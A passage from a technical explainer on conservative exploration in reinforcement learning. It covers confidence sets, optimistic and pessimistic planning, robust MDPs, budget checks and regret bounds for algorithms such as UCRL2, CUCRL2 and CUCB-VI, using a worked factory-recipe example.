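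UCRL2's bounds must also allow for a random number of visits to each pair, because the learner decides what to do next after seeing earlier results. If the plant gives up on the new recipe as soon as a few batches go wrong, its records end on a bad run, and a bound for a fixed number of trials doesn't apply. We can picture all future outcomes of the recipe as drawn in advance and stacked in order. The learner chooses when to take the next one but not what it is. If the bound holds for the first outcome, the first two, the first three and so on, it holds wherever the learner stops.

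Jaksch and colleagues therefore add up the failure probabilities over all possible visit counts as well as all pairs. At step $t$, they allow each count for each pair a probability of $\delta/(20t^7SA)$ for the transitions and $\delta/(60t^7SA)$ for the reward. There are fewer than $t$ possible counts and $SA$ pairs, so the set at step $t$ fails with probability below $\delta/(15t^6)$. Over all steps this comes to less than $0.07\,\delta$. After some simplification, their limits are

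$$d_r = \sqrt{\frac{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{2\max\{1,N\}}}, \qquad d_p = \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2At/\delta)}{\max\{1,N\}}}.$$

The union bound widens the ball only modestly because the radius depends on the logarithm of the failure probability. For the ball to contain the true probabilities after every one of the first 1,000 trials, the plant can allow a failure probability of one in a million for each trial. This raises the radius after 440 trials from 0.20 to 0.27, and the plant needs about 790 trials to bring it back to 0.20.

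### The set in the proof and the set in the tests

In their proof for continuing tasks, Garcelon and colleagues use an L1 ball with the radius

$$S\sqrt{\frac{14\,A\,L}{N}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{5SAT}{\delta}.$$

The paper does not calculate the radius for its warehouse test, but we can do so by assuming that $\delta$ is 0.05. The warehouse has room for six items, which gives seven stock levels, at most seven possible orders, and 28 feasible pairs of stock level and order. The radius stays above 2 until a pair has about 23,600 visits, and until then the ball allows every possible distribution. The test runs for 70,000 steps, so no more than two pairs could reach that number, and the average is 2,500 visits per pair. The proof's limit for the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, also stays above 1 until a pair has about 3,400 visits.

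The printed radius is probably larger than the proof needs. With the same numbers, UCRL2's radius falls below 2 after about 410 visits. Most of the difference comes from a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$, which is 7 here. Jaksch and colleagues get this factor later in their proof, when they add up the radii over the whole run. Garcelon and colleagues have it in the radius and not in the sum, so it may be in the wrong place. Their proof for episodic tasks uses the much smaller radius $\sqrt{2S\ln(3KSA/\delta)/N}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes. In their test on a grid of 12 cells, this radius would fall below 2 after about 100 visits if $\delta$ is 0.05.

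In the warehouse test itself, they used what they call "simplified" Bernstein intervals:

$$|\tilde p(s' \mid s,a)-\hat p(s' \mid s,a)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)\ln(SA/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{\ln(SA/\delta)}{N}.$$

The logarithm includes the number of pairs but not the number of steps, so these intervals don't account for repeated checking. They also omit the constants of the full Bernstein bound. At 2,500 visits, they allow a total difference of at most 0.15 from the observed frequencies. Full Bernstein intervals with a union bound over pairs, next states and visit counts would allow up to 0.46. UCRL2's radius would be 0.81, and the radius printed in the proof is 6.1.

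The tests therefore used a set with much narrower intervals than the one in the proof, and the theorem does not cover it. CUCRL2 never broke the floor in these tests, which shows that narrow intervals can be safe enough on a small simulated problem. With the printed radius, the learner would have had to treat almost every new policy as possibly worthless until the end of the run, so the results don't show that the guaranteed version would learn anything useful in the same time.

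The tests differ from the theory in two smaller ways. The simulated rewards include normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, while the proof assumes bounded rewards. The noise was only a tenth of the average reward, so this probably mattered little. The learner also re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data. Garcelon and colleagues note that this improves performance but means their regret proof no longer applies. It does not affect safety, because a lower bound from a later set is still valid if that set contains the true environment.

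### When the true environment is outside the set

The failure probability does not cover mistakes in the model, and more data may make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

Suppose the plant changes supplier after its 440 trials, and the new material turns the recipe into the bad version. The true distribution is now 0.6 away from the learner's frequencies, three times the ball's radius. New batches move the frequencies towards the true distribution, but they also shrink the ball. If the results follow the probabilities exactly, the ball doesn't contain the true distribution again until the total reaches about 4,000 batches, almost 3,600 after the change. The plant can detect the change much sooner by building a separate ball from the new batches alone. If nothing has changed, the old and new balls should overlap, because the true distribution is very likely in both. Here they stop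 overlapping after about 110 new batches.

Jaksch and colleagues handle an environment that goes through $\ell$ phases by discarding all data and restarting UCRL2 at steps $i^3/\ell^2$ for $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. Regret then grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The schedule requires knowing $\ell$, and the result bounds regret without guaranteeing a floor on performance. A conservative learner that restarted this way would have to treat every policy except the baseline as untried after each restart.

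Hidden state causes a similar error without any change over time. Suppose humidity affects spoilage but the plant doesn't record it. If humidity varies at random from batch to batch, the frequencies still give the right average. But if the operators prefer to try the new recipe on dry days, the frequencies describe dry days, and the learner will be too optimistic about using the recipe all year. To check for this, the plant can sort its trials by something that should make no difference, such as the season or the result of the previous batch, and build a ball for each group. If the balls don't overlap, the state leaves out something important. The check can't reveal the effect of humidity if there were no trials on humid days.

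The bound also assumes that each trial is an independent draw. The stack of outcomes accounts for the learner's own choices, but not for batches that share a cause. If each delivery of material supplies ten batches and all ten turn out alike, 440 batches contain only 44 independent results, and the correct radius is 0.63 instead of 0.2. Long runs of identical outcomes can indicate this dependence, as can larger differences between deliveries than chance would produce.

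Finally, engineers may narrow the intervals by hand because the guaranteed ones are too wide to be useful. This is partly justified, because Weissman's bound has to hold for every distribution, and for the plant's frequencies the actual chance of an error of 0.199 or more is below 0.0001, not 0.001. But the chance of an error larger than the radius rises quickly as the radius shrinks. Halving the radius to 0.1 raises the bound on the failure probability from 0.001 to about 0.68, and the actual probability to roughly 6% by a normal approximation.

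The learner's own records may not reveal that a set is too narrow. In a simulation, the designer knows the true probabilities and can count how often they fall outside the set. Counting violations of the floor, as Garcelon and colleagues did, is a weaker test, because a set can exclude the true environment many times before the learner runs a policy that violates the floor as a result.

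## Computing the optimistic policy and the pessimistic value

The plausible set contains infinitely many environments, so the learner cannot check each one. It can still find the best and worst cases by solving a small problem for each state-action pair and combining the solutions.

### Choosing the environment as part of the action

If the learner knew the environment, it could find the best policy by backward induction. At the last step, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. At the step before, it is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and average value of the next state, and so on back to the start:

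$$V_h(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') \right\}, \qquad V_{H+1}(s) = 0 .$$

This formula is the Bellman update. A learner with a plausible set doesn't know which rewards and probabilities to put into it. The method that Jaksch and colleagues use, extended value iteration, makes them part of the action. In the plant, the manager would choose a recipe together with any outcome probabilities inside that recipe's region. This turns the whole set into a single MDP with the same states and infinitely many actions. The best policy in this extended MDP is the optimistic policy, paired with the plausible environment that suits it best. The update becomes

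$$\overline V_h(s) = \max_a \left\{ \hat r(s,a) + d_r(s,a) + \max_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\overline V_{h+1}(s') \right\},$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the region of plausible transition distributions for the pair.

A continuing task has no last step to start from, so the learner starts with a value of zero for every state and repeats the update. After enough repetitions, each update raises every value by about the same amount, which is the highest gain any policy has in any plausible environment. UCRL2 stops when the largest and smallest increases differ by less than $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the current time step. The resulting policy's gain is within $1/\sqrt t$ of the highest.

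### The inner step

Although the region contains infinitely many distributions, one of its finitely many corners always attains the inner maximum, because the region has flat sides and the quantity to maximise is a weighted sum of the probabilities. For an L1 ball of radius $r$, Jaksch and colleagues use a procedure by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman that finds such a corner directly.

1. Sort the possible next states by value.
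2. Add $r/2$ to the observed frequency of the best one, or raise it to 1 if it would otherwise exceed 1.
3. Take the same amount of probability away from the worst next state. If that state doesn't have enough, take the rest from the second worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The amount is half the radius because moving probability changes two entries, and the L1 distance counts both.

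After 440 trials of the new recipe, the plant's frequencies are 0.5 fine, 0.3 mediocre and 0.2 spoiled, and the radius is 0.2. The estimated value is $0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.62$. The procedure moves 0.1 from spoiled to fine, which gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an optimistic value of 0.72. This is more than the usual recipe's 0.6, so the optimistic policy picks the new recipe.

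For each state-action pair, the procedure takes a number of operations proportional to the number of states $S$. The learner can sort the states once for all pairs, so a full update takes on the order of $S^2A$ operations. An ordinary Bellman update takes about as many, because it sums over all next states for every pair. In the warehouse with 28 feasible pairs and seven stock levels, a full update takes about 200 operations.

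The same idea works for other regions. If each next state has its own interval, the learner first gives every state its lowest allowed probability. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the highest-value state and filling each state to its upper limit in turn. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* also solves its inner problem by giving as much probability as possible to high-value states.

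In continuing tasks, repeated updates may never converge if the chosen policy moves through the states in a fixed cycle. An L1 ball with a positive radius prevents this because the procedure always gives the best state some probability, even when the system is already in that state. Intervals may not allow that probability, and Jaksch and colleagues point out that the proof then needs a further assumption or a standard transformation that breaks up cycles.

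### The worst case for a fixed policy

For the safety check, the learner keeps the policy $\pi$ fixed and replaces each maximum over the region with a minimum. If $a$ is the action that $\pi$ takes in state $s$ at step $h$, the update is

$$\underline V_h(s) = \hat r(s,a) - d_r(s,a) + \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\underline V_{h+1}(s') .$$

The inner step now moves probability from the best next state to the worst. Garcelon and colleagues show that this is the same planning problem with every reward negated, so the learner can use the same program for both.

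In the plant, the pessimistic step moves 0.1 from fine to spoiled. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the pessimistic value is $0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52$. This is below the floor of 0.54, so batches made with the new recipe might fall short of the floor on average. The learner can run one only if it has enough budget to cover the difference.

If the frequencies stay the same, the pessimistic value reaches 0.54 after about 680 trials, when the radius has shrunk to 0.16. If the frequencies were those of the good version, with an estimated value of 0.72, about 135 trials would be enough. With an estimated value of only 0.62, the plant would need nearly 10,900 trials to show that the new recipe is at least as good as the usual one. These figures are for a single check. A learner that wants the bound to hold after every one of the first 2,000 trials needs a wider ball, which raises the 680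 trials to about 1,270.

The pessimistic value is a true lower bound whenever the true environment is in the set. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, where both values are zero. Suppose $\underline V_{h+1} \le V^{\pi}_{h+1}$ in every state, and let $r^\star$ and $p^\star$ be the true rewards and probabilities. Then

$$\underline V_h(s) \;\le\; r^\star(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p^\star(s' \mid s,a)\,\underline V_{h+1}(s') \;\le\; r^\star(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p^\star(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}_{h+1}(s') \;=\; V^{\pi}_h(s).$$

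The first inequality holds because the minimum over a region can't exceed the result for one of its members, and the true distribution is a member. The second holds because probabilities are never negative.

For continuing tasks, Garcelon and colleagues prove a similar bound on the total reward over $t$ steps from any starting state:

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\middle|\, s_1 = s, \pi\right] \;\ge\; t\,(\underline g - \varepsilon) - \mathrm{sp}(\underline v).$$

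Here $\underline g$ is the pessimistic gain, $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy at which the iteration stopped, and $\underline v$ is the list of state values it produced. The span, $\mathrm{sp}(\underline v)$, is the difference between the largest and smallest of these values. Subtracting it allows for the reward the policy may lose by starting in a bad state. The learner subtracts it at each switch to a new policy, so frequent switching weakens the bound on the whole run.

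### Adding or subtracting a bonus

In episodic tasks, the learner can avoid the search for extreme distributions. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, plan with the observed frequencies and add a bonus to each reward to allow for estimation error. Their algorithm, UCB-VI, is the basis of Garcelon and colleagues' conservative algorithm for episodes. To evaluate a fixed policy pessimistically, Garcelon and colleagues subtract the bonus instead:

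$$\underline V_h(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\left( \hat r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,\underline V_{h+1}(s') \right).$$

The bonus $b(s,a)$ has one part for the error in the reward and another for the error in the average value of the next state. With an L1 ball, the second error is at most $r/2$ times the difference between the highest and lowest values of the possible next states. In the plant, this bound is $0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.1$, so the bonus gives the same 0.72 and 0.52 as the exact procedure.

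The two methods don't always agree. A simple bonus may take the range of later rewards to be the whole horizon, which is 2 in the plant, even though only one sale remains. The bonus then becomes 0.2 and the values become 0.82 and 0.42. With little data, subtracting a bonus can even give a negative value, although no environment in the plausible set has negative rewards. The learner can raise such values to zero without losing the guarantee.

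Either way, the allowances add up over an episode. Consider a task with 10 steps, known rewards between 0 and 1, and a radius of 0.2 for every pair. After the first transition, up to nine units of reward remain, so the allowance at that step can be as large as 0.9. It can be 0.8 at the second step, and so on down to zero. Together, the allowances can lower the pessimistic value by up to 4.5, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the plant, the same radius lowers the value by only 0.1 because only one transition is uncertain.

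### Why the pessimistic value needs more data

The two computations are nearly identical, but a guarantee for the pessimistic value is harder to get.

An optimistic learner's highest estimate must be at least the true value of the best policy. That policy is unknown but doesn't depend on the data, so the learner only has to bound the error in one average for each state-action pair and step, the average of the best policy's value over the next states. This error doesn't grow with the number of possible next states.

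Azar and colleagues use this to improve on earlier regret bounds. When the total number of steps $T$ is large, their bound is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while they give the bound for UCRL2 as $HS\sqrt{AT}$. With 10 states and a horizon of 10, the new bound is about 10 times smaller. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers have now shown that model-based algorithms can be statistically optimal for exploration in tabular problems, even with very little data.

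The safety check can't rely on the same argument, because the learner uses the data to choose the policy it then evaluates. Garcelon and colleagues therefore require their allowance to hold for every list of next-state values between 0 and $H$. This covers any policy the learner might choose, but it makes the allowance proportional to $\sqrt S$.

The difference is large when there are many next states. Suppose an action has been tried 440 times, the values of the next states range from 0 to 1, and the learner accepts a failure probability of 0.001. If the values are fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 0.09 for any number of next states. An L1 ball gives 0.10 with three next states and 0.29 with 100.

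The plant could use the simpler bound for the new recipe, because the sale prices are fixed and no later decision affects them. The pessimistic value would then reach the floor after about 540 trials instead of 680. Most MDPs can't use this bound, because the value of the next state depends on what the policy does there. Li and colleagues' StepMix uses a sharper lower bound that avoids some of the extra trials in episodic tasks.

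### Slow policies in continuing tasks

In continuing tasks, the learner has to bound the span as well as the gain. Jaksch and colleagues show that the span of the optimistic values is at most the diameter $D$, which is the average time to travel between the two states that are furthest apart, using the fastest policy for each journey. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so travelling from one state to another loses at most $D$ on average. If one state's value exceeded another's by more than $D$, a planner starting in the worse state could travel to the better one and do better than its supposed best value.

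This argument needs a planner that can choose its actions. In the pessimistic calculation the policy is fixed, so it may take a very slow route or never leave a bad part of the environment. Garcelon and colleagues replace $D$ with the worst-case diameter

$$\Upsilon = \max_{s \ne s'} \max_{\pi} \mathbb E\left[\tau_\pi(s' \mid s)\right],$$

where $\tau_\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the time that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $s$ to $s'$. To keep this finite, they assume that the environment is ergodic, so that every policy eventually reaches every state. Jaksch and colleagues only need some policy to connect each pair of states.

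The two diameters can be very different. For example, suppose a robot moves along a row of seven positions. At each step it tries to move left or right, and with probability 0.1 it goes the opposite way. It stays put if a move would take it off the row. Getting from the left end to the right end takes 7.3 steps on average if the robot always tries to go right, and about 747,000 if it always tries to go left. So $D$ is 7.3 and $\Upsilon$ is about 747,000.

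Many real systems aren't ergodic. A shop that never orders will sell out and never return to full stock. The warehouse in Garcelon and colleagues' main test allows this policy, so it violates the ergodicity assumption. The lower bound on reward still holds there, since its proof uses only the span that the learner has calculated. But the theory no longer bounds that span, or how long the learner may have to stay with the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration in continuing tasks needs the assumption and the worst-case diameter.

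### Robust planning and rectangular sets

Researchers in operations research had already studied worst cases over sets of MDPs. In a robust MDP, the planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value, $\max_\pi \min_{M} V^{\pi}(M)$, as if an adversary would then choose the MDP in which that policy has the lowest value. The pessimistic step solves only the adversary's problem, the minimization over $M$, for a policy that the learner has chosen by optimism.

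A learner that chose its policy by the robust criterion would explore much less. In the plant, it would choose the usual recipe, whose worst-case value of 0.6 is higher than the new recipe's 0.52. Batches made with the usual recipe provide no data about the new one, so this choice would never change. Conservative exploration avoids this by using the worst case only to decide whether to allow a trial.

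Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, identified rectangularity as the condition that makes these games easy to solve. A set is rectangular if the adversary's choice for one state-action pair at one step doesn't restrict its choices anywhere else. The plausible set is rectangular because its limits for different pairs are independent, so backward induction works as before. Without rectangularity, choosing the worst probabilities for one pair might rule out the worst ones for another, and the planner would have to consider all pairs together. Iyengar's results also apply to the best case, where a helper replaces the adversary, so they cover both the optimistic policy and the pessimistic value.

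In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) show that robust planning takes little more computation than ordinary planning when the uncertainty sets are based on likelihood or entropy. In their path-planning example, a robust route had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the usual optimal route, even with only a rough guess at the level of uncertainty. Their shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warns that separate intervals for each probability can describe statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

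The choice of region can decide whether a policy passes the check. Iyengar describes a region based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with a size taken from a large-sample approximation. For the plant's 440 trials and a confidence level of 99.9%, it gives a pessimistic value of about 0.55, just above the floor. The Kullback-Leibler region from the counting argument gives 0.50, and the L1 ball gives 0.52. But the confidence level of Iyengar's region holds only approximately. Iyengar also measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the counting argument, which gives zero probability to any outcome that has never occurred. This is a serious fault in a safety check, because the calculation would treat spoilage as impossible if no batch had spoiled so far.

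### What rectangularity costs

Independent limits can make the bound much looser. Suppose the plant has 16 production lines, each with its own unknown probabilities for the new recipe, and an episode is one batch on each line. Each line has had 440 trials, with the same frequencies as before. The estimated total is $16 \times 0.62 = 9.92$ and the floor is $16 \times 0.54 = 8.64$. A rectangular set lowers the value of every line by 0.1, so the pessimistic total is 8.32, which is below the floor, and the new recipe fails.

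If the plant had decided in advance to evaluate only this policy, it could apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the total. With a failure probability of 0.001, the allowance is 0.35 and the lower bound is 9.57, well above the floor. The rectangular allowance grows in proportion to the number of lines, while the direct one grows with the square root of that number. The rectangular allowance is larger partly because it covers every policy and partly because it lets all 16 errors reach their limits together.

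The adversary in a rectangular set can also change the probabilities over time, even for the same state and action, although a real environment may have fixed probabilities that the learner doesn't know. Nilim and El Ghaoui say the game with fixed probabilities seems hard to solve, so they use the time-varying game as a cautious approximation. Li and Shapiro (2023) examine how rectangularity affects the relation between games played step by step and problems in which the adversary chooses once.

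How much this freedom matters depends on the task. Iyengar proved that in infinite tasks with discounted rewards, a policy that always acts the same way in the same state has the same worst-case value in both games, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice. It may gain something in short episodes. A state that leads to reward only after many steps is valuable at the start and worthless near the end, so the worst next state can change from one step to the next. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that for discounted costs, the gap between the best worst-case results in the two games shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

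The two games also differ in what a planner can learn. If the probabilities are fixed, early results help predict later ones, and a policy that adapts to them can do better than one that doesn't. If an adversary can choose the probabilities again at every step, past results don't help, so a robust planner that uses a rectangular set assigns no value to the information an action would provide.

### The same sets in offline learning

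In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed set of records and can't run trials. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a version of the method for this case. It uses past observations to build a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

Many other offline methods discourage actions that are rare or missing in the records, often by subtracting a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, interpret these methods, too, as planning for the worst, or nearly the worst, environment consistent with the data. The methods differ in which environments they include and how strongly they guard against them. The penalty plays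 the same role as the subtracted bonus in episodic tasks, but in large problems it usually comes from disagreement among several learned models and has no guaranteed confidence level.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two arms. All the records come from the first arm, which gives a reward half the time. The learned models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. With a large enough penalty, the learner always picks the first arm, even when the second is much better. Their Bayesian alternative maximises the learner's average result over the plausible models and lets it adapt once it starts acting. The learner tries the second arm briefly and keeps whichever works better. It loses a little reward when the second arm is worse and gains a lot when it is better. On 33 standard datasets, their algorithm NEUBAY performed about as well as the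 leading conservative methods overall and set new best results on seven.

However, an average over models can't replace the pessimistic value in a safety check. If the plant starts by treating all outcome probabilities as equally likely, its average estimate for the new recipe after 440 trials is 0.619. That is above both the floor and the usual recipe's 0.6, but the true value could still be 0.52.

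## Checking a policy before running it, and what the check costs

Under a cumulative condition, whether the learner may run a policy depends on both the policy's pessimistic value and the budget from earlier episodes. CUCB-VI, the episodic algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues, combines the two. In each episode $k$, the learner takes these steps.

1. Compute the optimistic policy $\pi_k$ from the data so far.
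2. Compute its pessimistic value $\underline V_k$ by planning with the bonus subtracted.
3. Add up the recorded pessimistic values of all earlier exploratory episodes, the baseline's value for every earlier baseline episode, and $\underline V_k$.
4. If the total is at least $(1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b}$, run $\pi_k$ and record $\underline V_k$. Otherwise, run the baseline.
5. After an exploratory episode, add its transitions and rewards to the data.

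If $E$ is the set of earlier exploratory episodes and $n_b$ the number of earlier baseline episodes, the check is

$$\sum_{l \in E} \underline V_l + n_b V^{\pi_b} + \underline V_k \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b} .$$

The learner uses pessimistic values even for finished episodes, because it has seen only one random outcome of each and the condition concerns averages. Episodes may start in different states if the learner sees the starting state before choosing a policy. In that case, it adds up the baseline's values for the starting states that occurred.

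Step 5 discards the data from baseline episodes. In most tasks the baseline and the candidate share many state-action pairs, so the learner would do better to keep those data, as CUCRL2 does.

### What each trial costs

An exploratory episode changes the recorded budget by $\underline V_k - (1-\alpha)V^{\pi_b}$, which is usually negative at first. In the plant, where the floor is 0.54, each usual batch adds 0.06 to the budget to offset these decreases.

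| Pessimistic value of the new recipe | Change in the budget per trial | Usual batches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.54 | 9 for each trial |
| 0.30 | -0.24 | 4 for each trial |
| 0.48 | -0.06 | 1 for each trial |
| 0.52 | -0.02 | 1 for every 3 trials |
| 0.54 | 0 | none |
| 0.60 | +0.06 | none |

Exploration therefore uses less of the budget as the data accumulate. Above 0.54, each trial adds to the budget, as a usual batch does.

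To follow a whole run, we assume that the observed frequencies always equal the true probabilities. The L1 ball has to contain the true probabilities after every one of the first 2,000 trials, with a total failure probability of 0.001. The next table shows what the plant does before it can either use the new recipe freely or give it up.

| True probabilities (fine, mediocre, spoiled) | True value | Usual batches | Trials | Result |
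|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.72 | about 560 | about 250 | the new recipe passes without using the budget |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.62 | about 1,470 | about 1,270 | the new recipe passes without using the budget |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.40 | about 1,350 | about 200 | the optimistic value falls below 0.6 and the learner stops trying |

In the first case, the delay reduces total reward by about 68 units, because each batch made with the usual recipe earns 0.12 less than one made with the new recipe. In the last case, the plant earns 4.4% less than it would have with the usual recipe alone, although the manager allowed a loss of 10%. The learner used less than half of the permitted loss because it counted each trial at its pessimistic value, and the true value was higher.

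### Why the check is safe

Suppose that every plausible set contains the true environment, which has probability at least $1-\delta$. Then no recorded value exceeds the true value of the policy it belongs to. If the learner explores in episode $k$, the check gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j} \;\ge\; \sum_{l \in E} \underline V_l + n_b V^{\pi_b} + \underline V_k \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b} .$$

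If it runs the baseline instead, the total rises by $V^{\pi_b}$ and the requirement by only $(1-\alpha)V^{\pi_b}$. So if the condition held after episode $k-1$, it still holds after episode $k$. Both sides are zero before the first episode, so the condition holds throughout.

The proof doesn't depend on how the candidate policy was chosen. The lower bound holds for all policies at once, so the same check would apply to one an engineer proposed by hand. Choosing candidates optimistically affects only how fast the learner improves.

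### Tasks that never reset

CUCRL2 applies the same idea to continuing tasks. It keeps each policy for a phase of many steps and checks a new candidate at the start of each phase. The check is harder here because a policy's early rewards depend on its starting state, the length of a phase is unknown in advance, and each new policy may start in a bad state.

The starting state enters through the bias $h^{\pi}(s)$, which measures how much more or less than its long-run average a policy earns in total because it starts in state $s$. Over $t$ steps, the expected reward is

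$$t\,g^{\pi} + h^{\pi}(s) - \mathbb E\left[h^{\pi}(s_{t+1})\right],$$

so it differs from $t\,g^{\pi}$ by at most the span of the bias, $\mathrm{sp}(h^{\pi})$. The baseline can therefore earn at most $t\,g_b + \mathrm{sp}_b$, where $g_b$ is its gain and $\mathrm{sp}_b$ its span. For an exploratory phase $j$ of $T_j$ steps, the pessimistic calculation gives a reward of at least $T_j(\underline g_j - \varepsilon_j) - \mathrm{sp}_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is the accuracy of the planning.

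To deal with the unknown length, CUCRL2 borrows a rule from earlier work by Yi Ouyang and colleagues: a phase may be at most one step longer than the one before. If the candidate's pessimistic gain is below the floor, the worst case is a phase of the full $T_{k-1}+1$ steps. If it is above the floor, the worst case is that the phase ends at once and adds nothing. Putting these bounds into the conservative condition gives the check

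$$\sum_{j<k}\Big[T_j\big(\underline g_j-\varepsilon_j-(1-\alpha)g_b\big)-\mathrm{sp}_j\Big] + (T_{k-1}+1)\min\{0,\ \underline g_k-\varepsilon_k-(1-\alpha)g_b\} - \mathrm{sp}_k-(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sp}_b \;\ge\; 0 .$$

For earlier baseline phases, the learner uses the known gain and span and sets $\varepsilon_j$ to zero.

In the main text of Garcelon and colleagues' paper, the first sum in this inequality subtracts all of $g_b$ instead of $(1-\alpha)g_b$, and the candidate's span $\mathrm{sp}_k$ is missing. With that sum, a baseline phase would add nothing to the budget but its span would still be subtracted, so the budget could never grow enough for a first trial. The proof in the appendix includes both the factor $(1-\alpha)$ and the candidate's span, so the main text probably contains a misprint, and the appendix version is the better one to implement.

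The deductions for switching policies can be large compared with what the baseline adds. In the warehouse test, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each baseline step adds 0.0565, so a baseline phase needs at least 12 steps to offset its deduction of 0.651. The early phases are shorter because each can be at most one step longer than the last. The learner can avoid most of these deductions by treating consecutive baseline phases as one, since it doesn't change policy between them.

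The check also seems to omit the return to the baseline after an exploratory phase. The baseline may start from a bad state and earn less than the floor for a while. If the budget is nearly zero at that point, the total could briefly fall below the requirement. Keeping an extra $\mathrm{sp}_b$ in reserve before each exploratory phase would cover this shortfall. In the warehouse, that reserve is little more than the reward of one step.

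### How long the learner stays with the baseline

The conservative condition adds to regret only through the episodes in which the learner runs the baseline. Each of these episodes adds $\Delta_0 = V^{\star}-V^{\pi_b}$, the difference in value between the best policy and the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues bound the number of these episodes by looking at the last time the check failed.

Suppose the learner had run $n$ exploratory episodes by then. Each candidate was optimistic, so its optimistic value was at least $V^{\star}$. Its pessimistic value was lower by the width of the interval between the two. In tabular problems, these widths add up to at most $C\sqrt n$ over $n$ episodes, where $C$ depends on the size of the problem, because each visit narrows the intervals for later ones. The exploratory episodes therefore needed a budget of at most about

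$$C\sqrt n - \left(\Delta_0 + \alpha V^{\pi_b}\right) n \;\le\; \frac{C^2}{4\left(\Delta_0+\alpha V^{\pi_b}\right)} .$$

The square root dominates when $n$ is small and the linear term when $n$ is large, so the deficit has a maximum that doesn't depend on the length of the run. Dividing this maximum by $\alpha V^{\pi_b}$, the amount each baseline episode adds, gives the number of baseline episodes.

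For CUCB-VI, this leads to a regret bound of the form

$$R(K) \;\le\; R_{\text{UCB-VI}}(K) + \Delta_0 N_b, \qquad N_b \;\lesssim\; \frac{S^2AH^5L^2}{\alpha V^{\pi_b}\left(\Delta_0+\alpha V^{\pi_b}\right)}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{3KHSA}{\delta},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The first term is the regret of the ordinary optimistic learner. $N_b$ is the number of baseline episodes, and its numerator measures how much the learner has to find out. The paper's formula omits the factor $\Delta_0$, although the proof includes it. The main text also describes $N_b$ as logarithmic in the length of the run, while the proof has the square of a logarithm. The growth is slow either way. With 12 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, going from a thousand episodes to a million only doubles the bound on $N_b$.

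The regret bound for CUCRL2 has three parts. Ignoring logarithms and constants, they are

$$DS\sqrt{AT} \;+\; (g^{\star}-g_b)\,N_b \;+\; \mathrm{sp}_b\sqrt{SAT},$$

where $g^{\star}$ is the best possible gain, $D$ is the diameter and $N_b$ now counts steps. The first part is UCRL2's own regret, the second is the cost of running the baseline, and the third allows for random variation and switching during baseline phases. The number of baseline steps is at most of order

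$$\sqrt{SAT} \;+\; \frac{\sqrt{SAT}\,(D+\Upsilon+\mathrm{sp}_b)}{\alpha g_b} \;+\; \frac{S^2A\,(D+\Upsilon)^2}{(\alpha g_b)^2},$$

where $\Upsilon$ is the worst-case diameter. The first term comes from the number of phases. The second is the budget needed for switching charges and random variation, and the third is the budget needed to learn the environment. Baseline play can thus grow like the square root of time, while its share of all steps still shrinks to zero.

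Garcelon and colleagues take this growth as a sign that conservative exploration is harder in continuing tasks than in bandits, but it may come from their proof instead. The $\sqrt T$ terms are sums over phases before the last baseline phase, yet the proof bounds them using the length of the whole run. Using only the number of steps up to that phase, the same argument seems to give a limit that grows only with powers of $\ln T$, as it does for episodes.

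The two bounds are useful mainly for showing how the waiting time depends on $\alpha$, the baseline and the length of the run. They don't predict how long a real learner will wait. For the warehouse with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the full version of the last term exceeds 30 million steps even without the diameters, while the test lasted only 70,000 steps.

### The least budget any learner needs

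Yang and colleagues turned this budget calculation into a general method. If an ordinary learner has regret of at most $C\sqrt t$ after $t$ episodes, its deficit below the floor is at most $C^2/(4(\Delta_0+\alpha V^{\pi_b}))$. A conservative learner can run the baseline until it has built up a surplus of that size, then explore without further checks. They call this two-stage plan Budget-Exploration.

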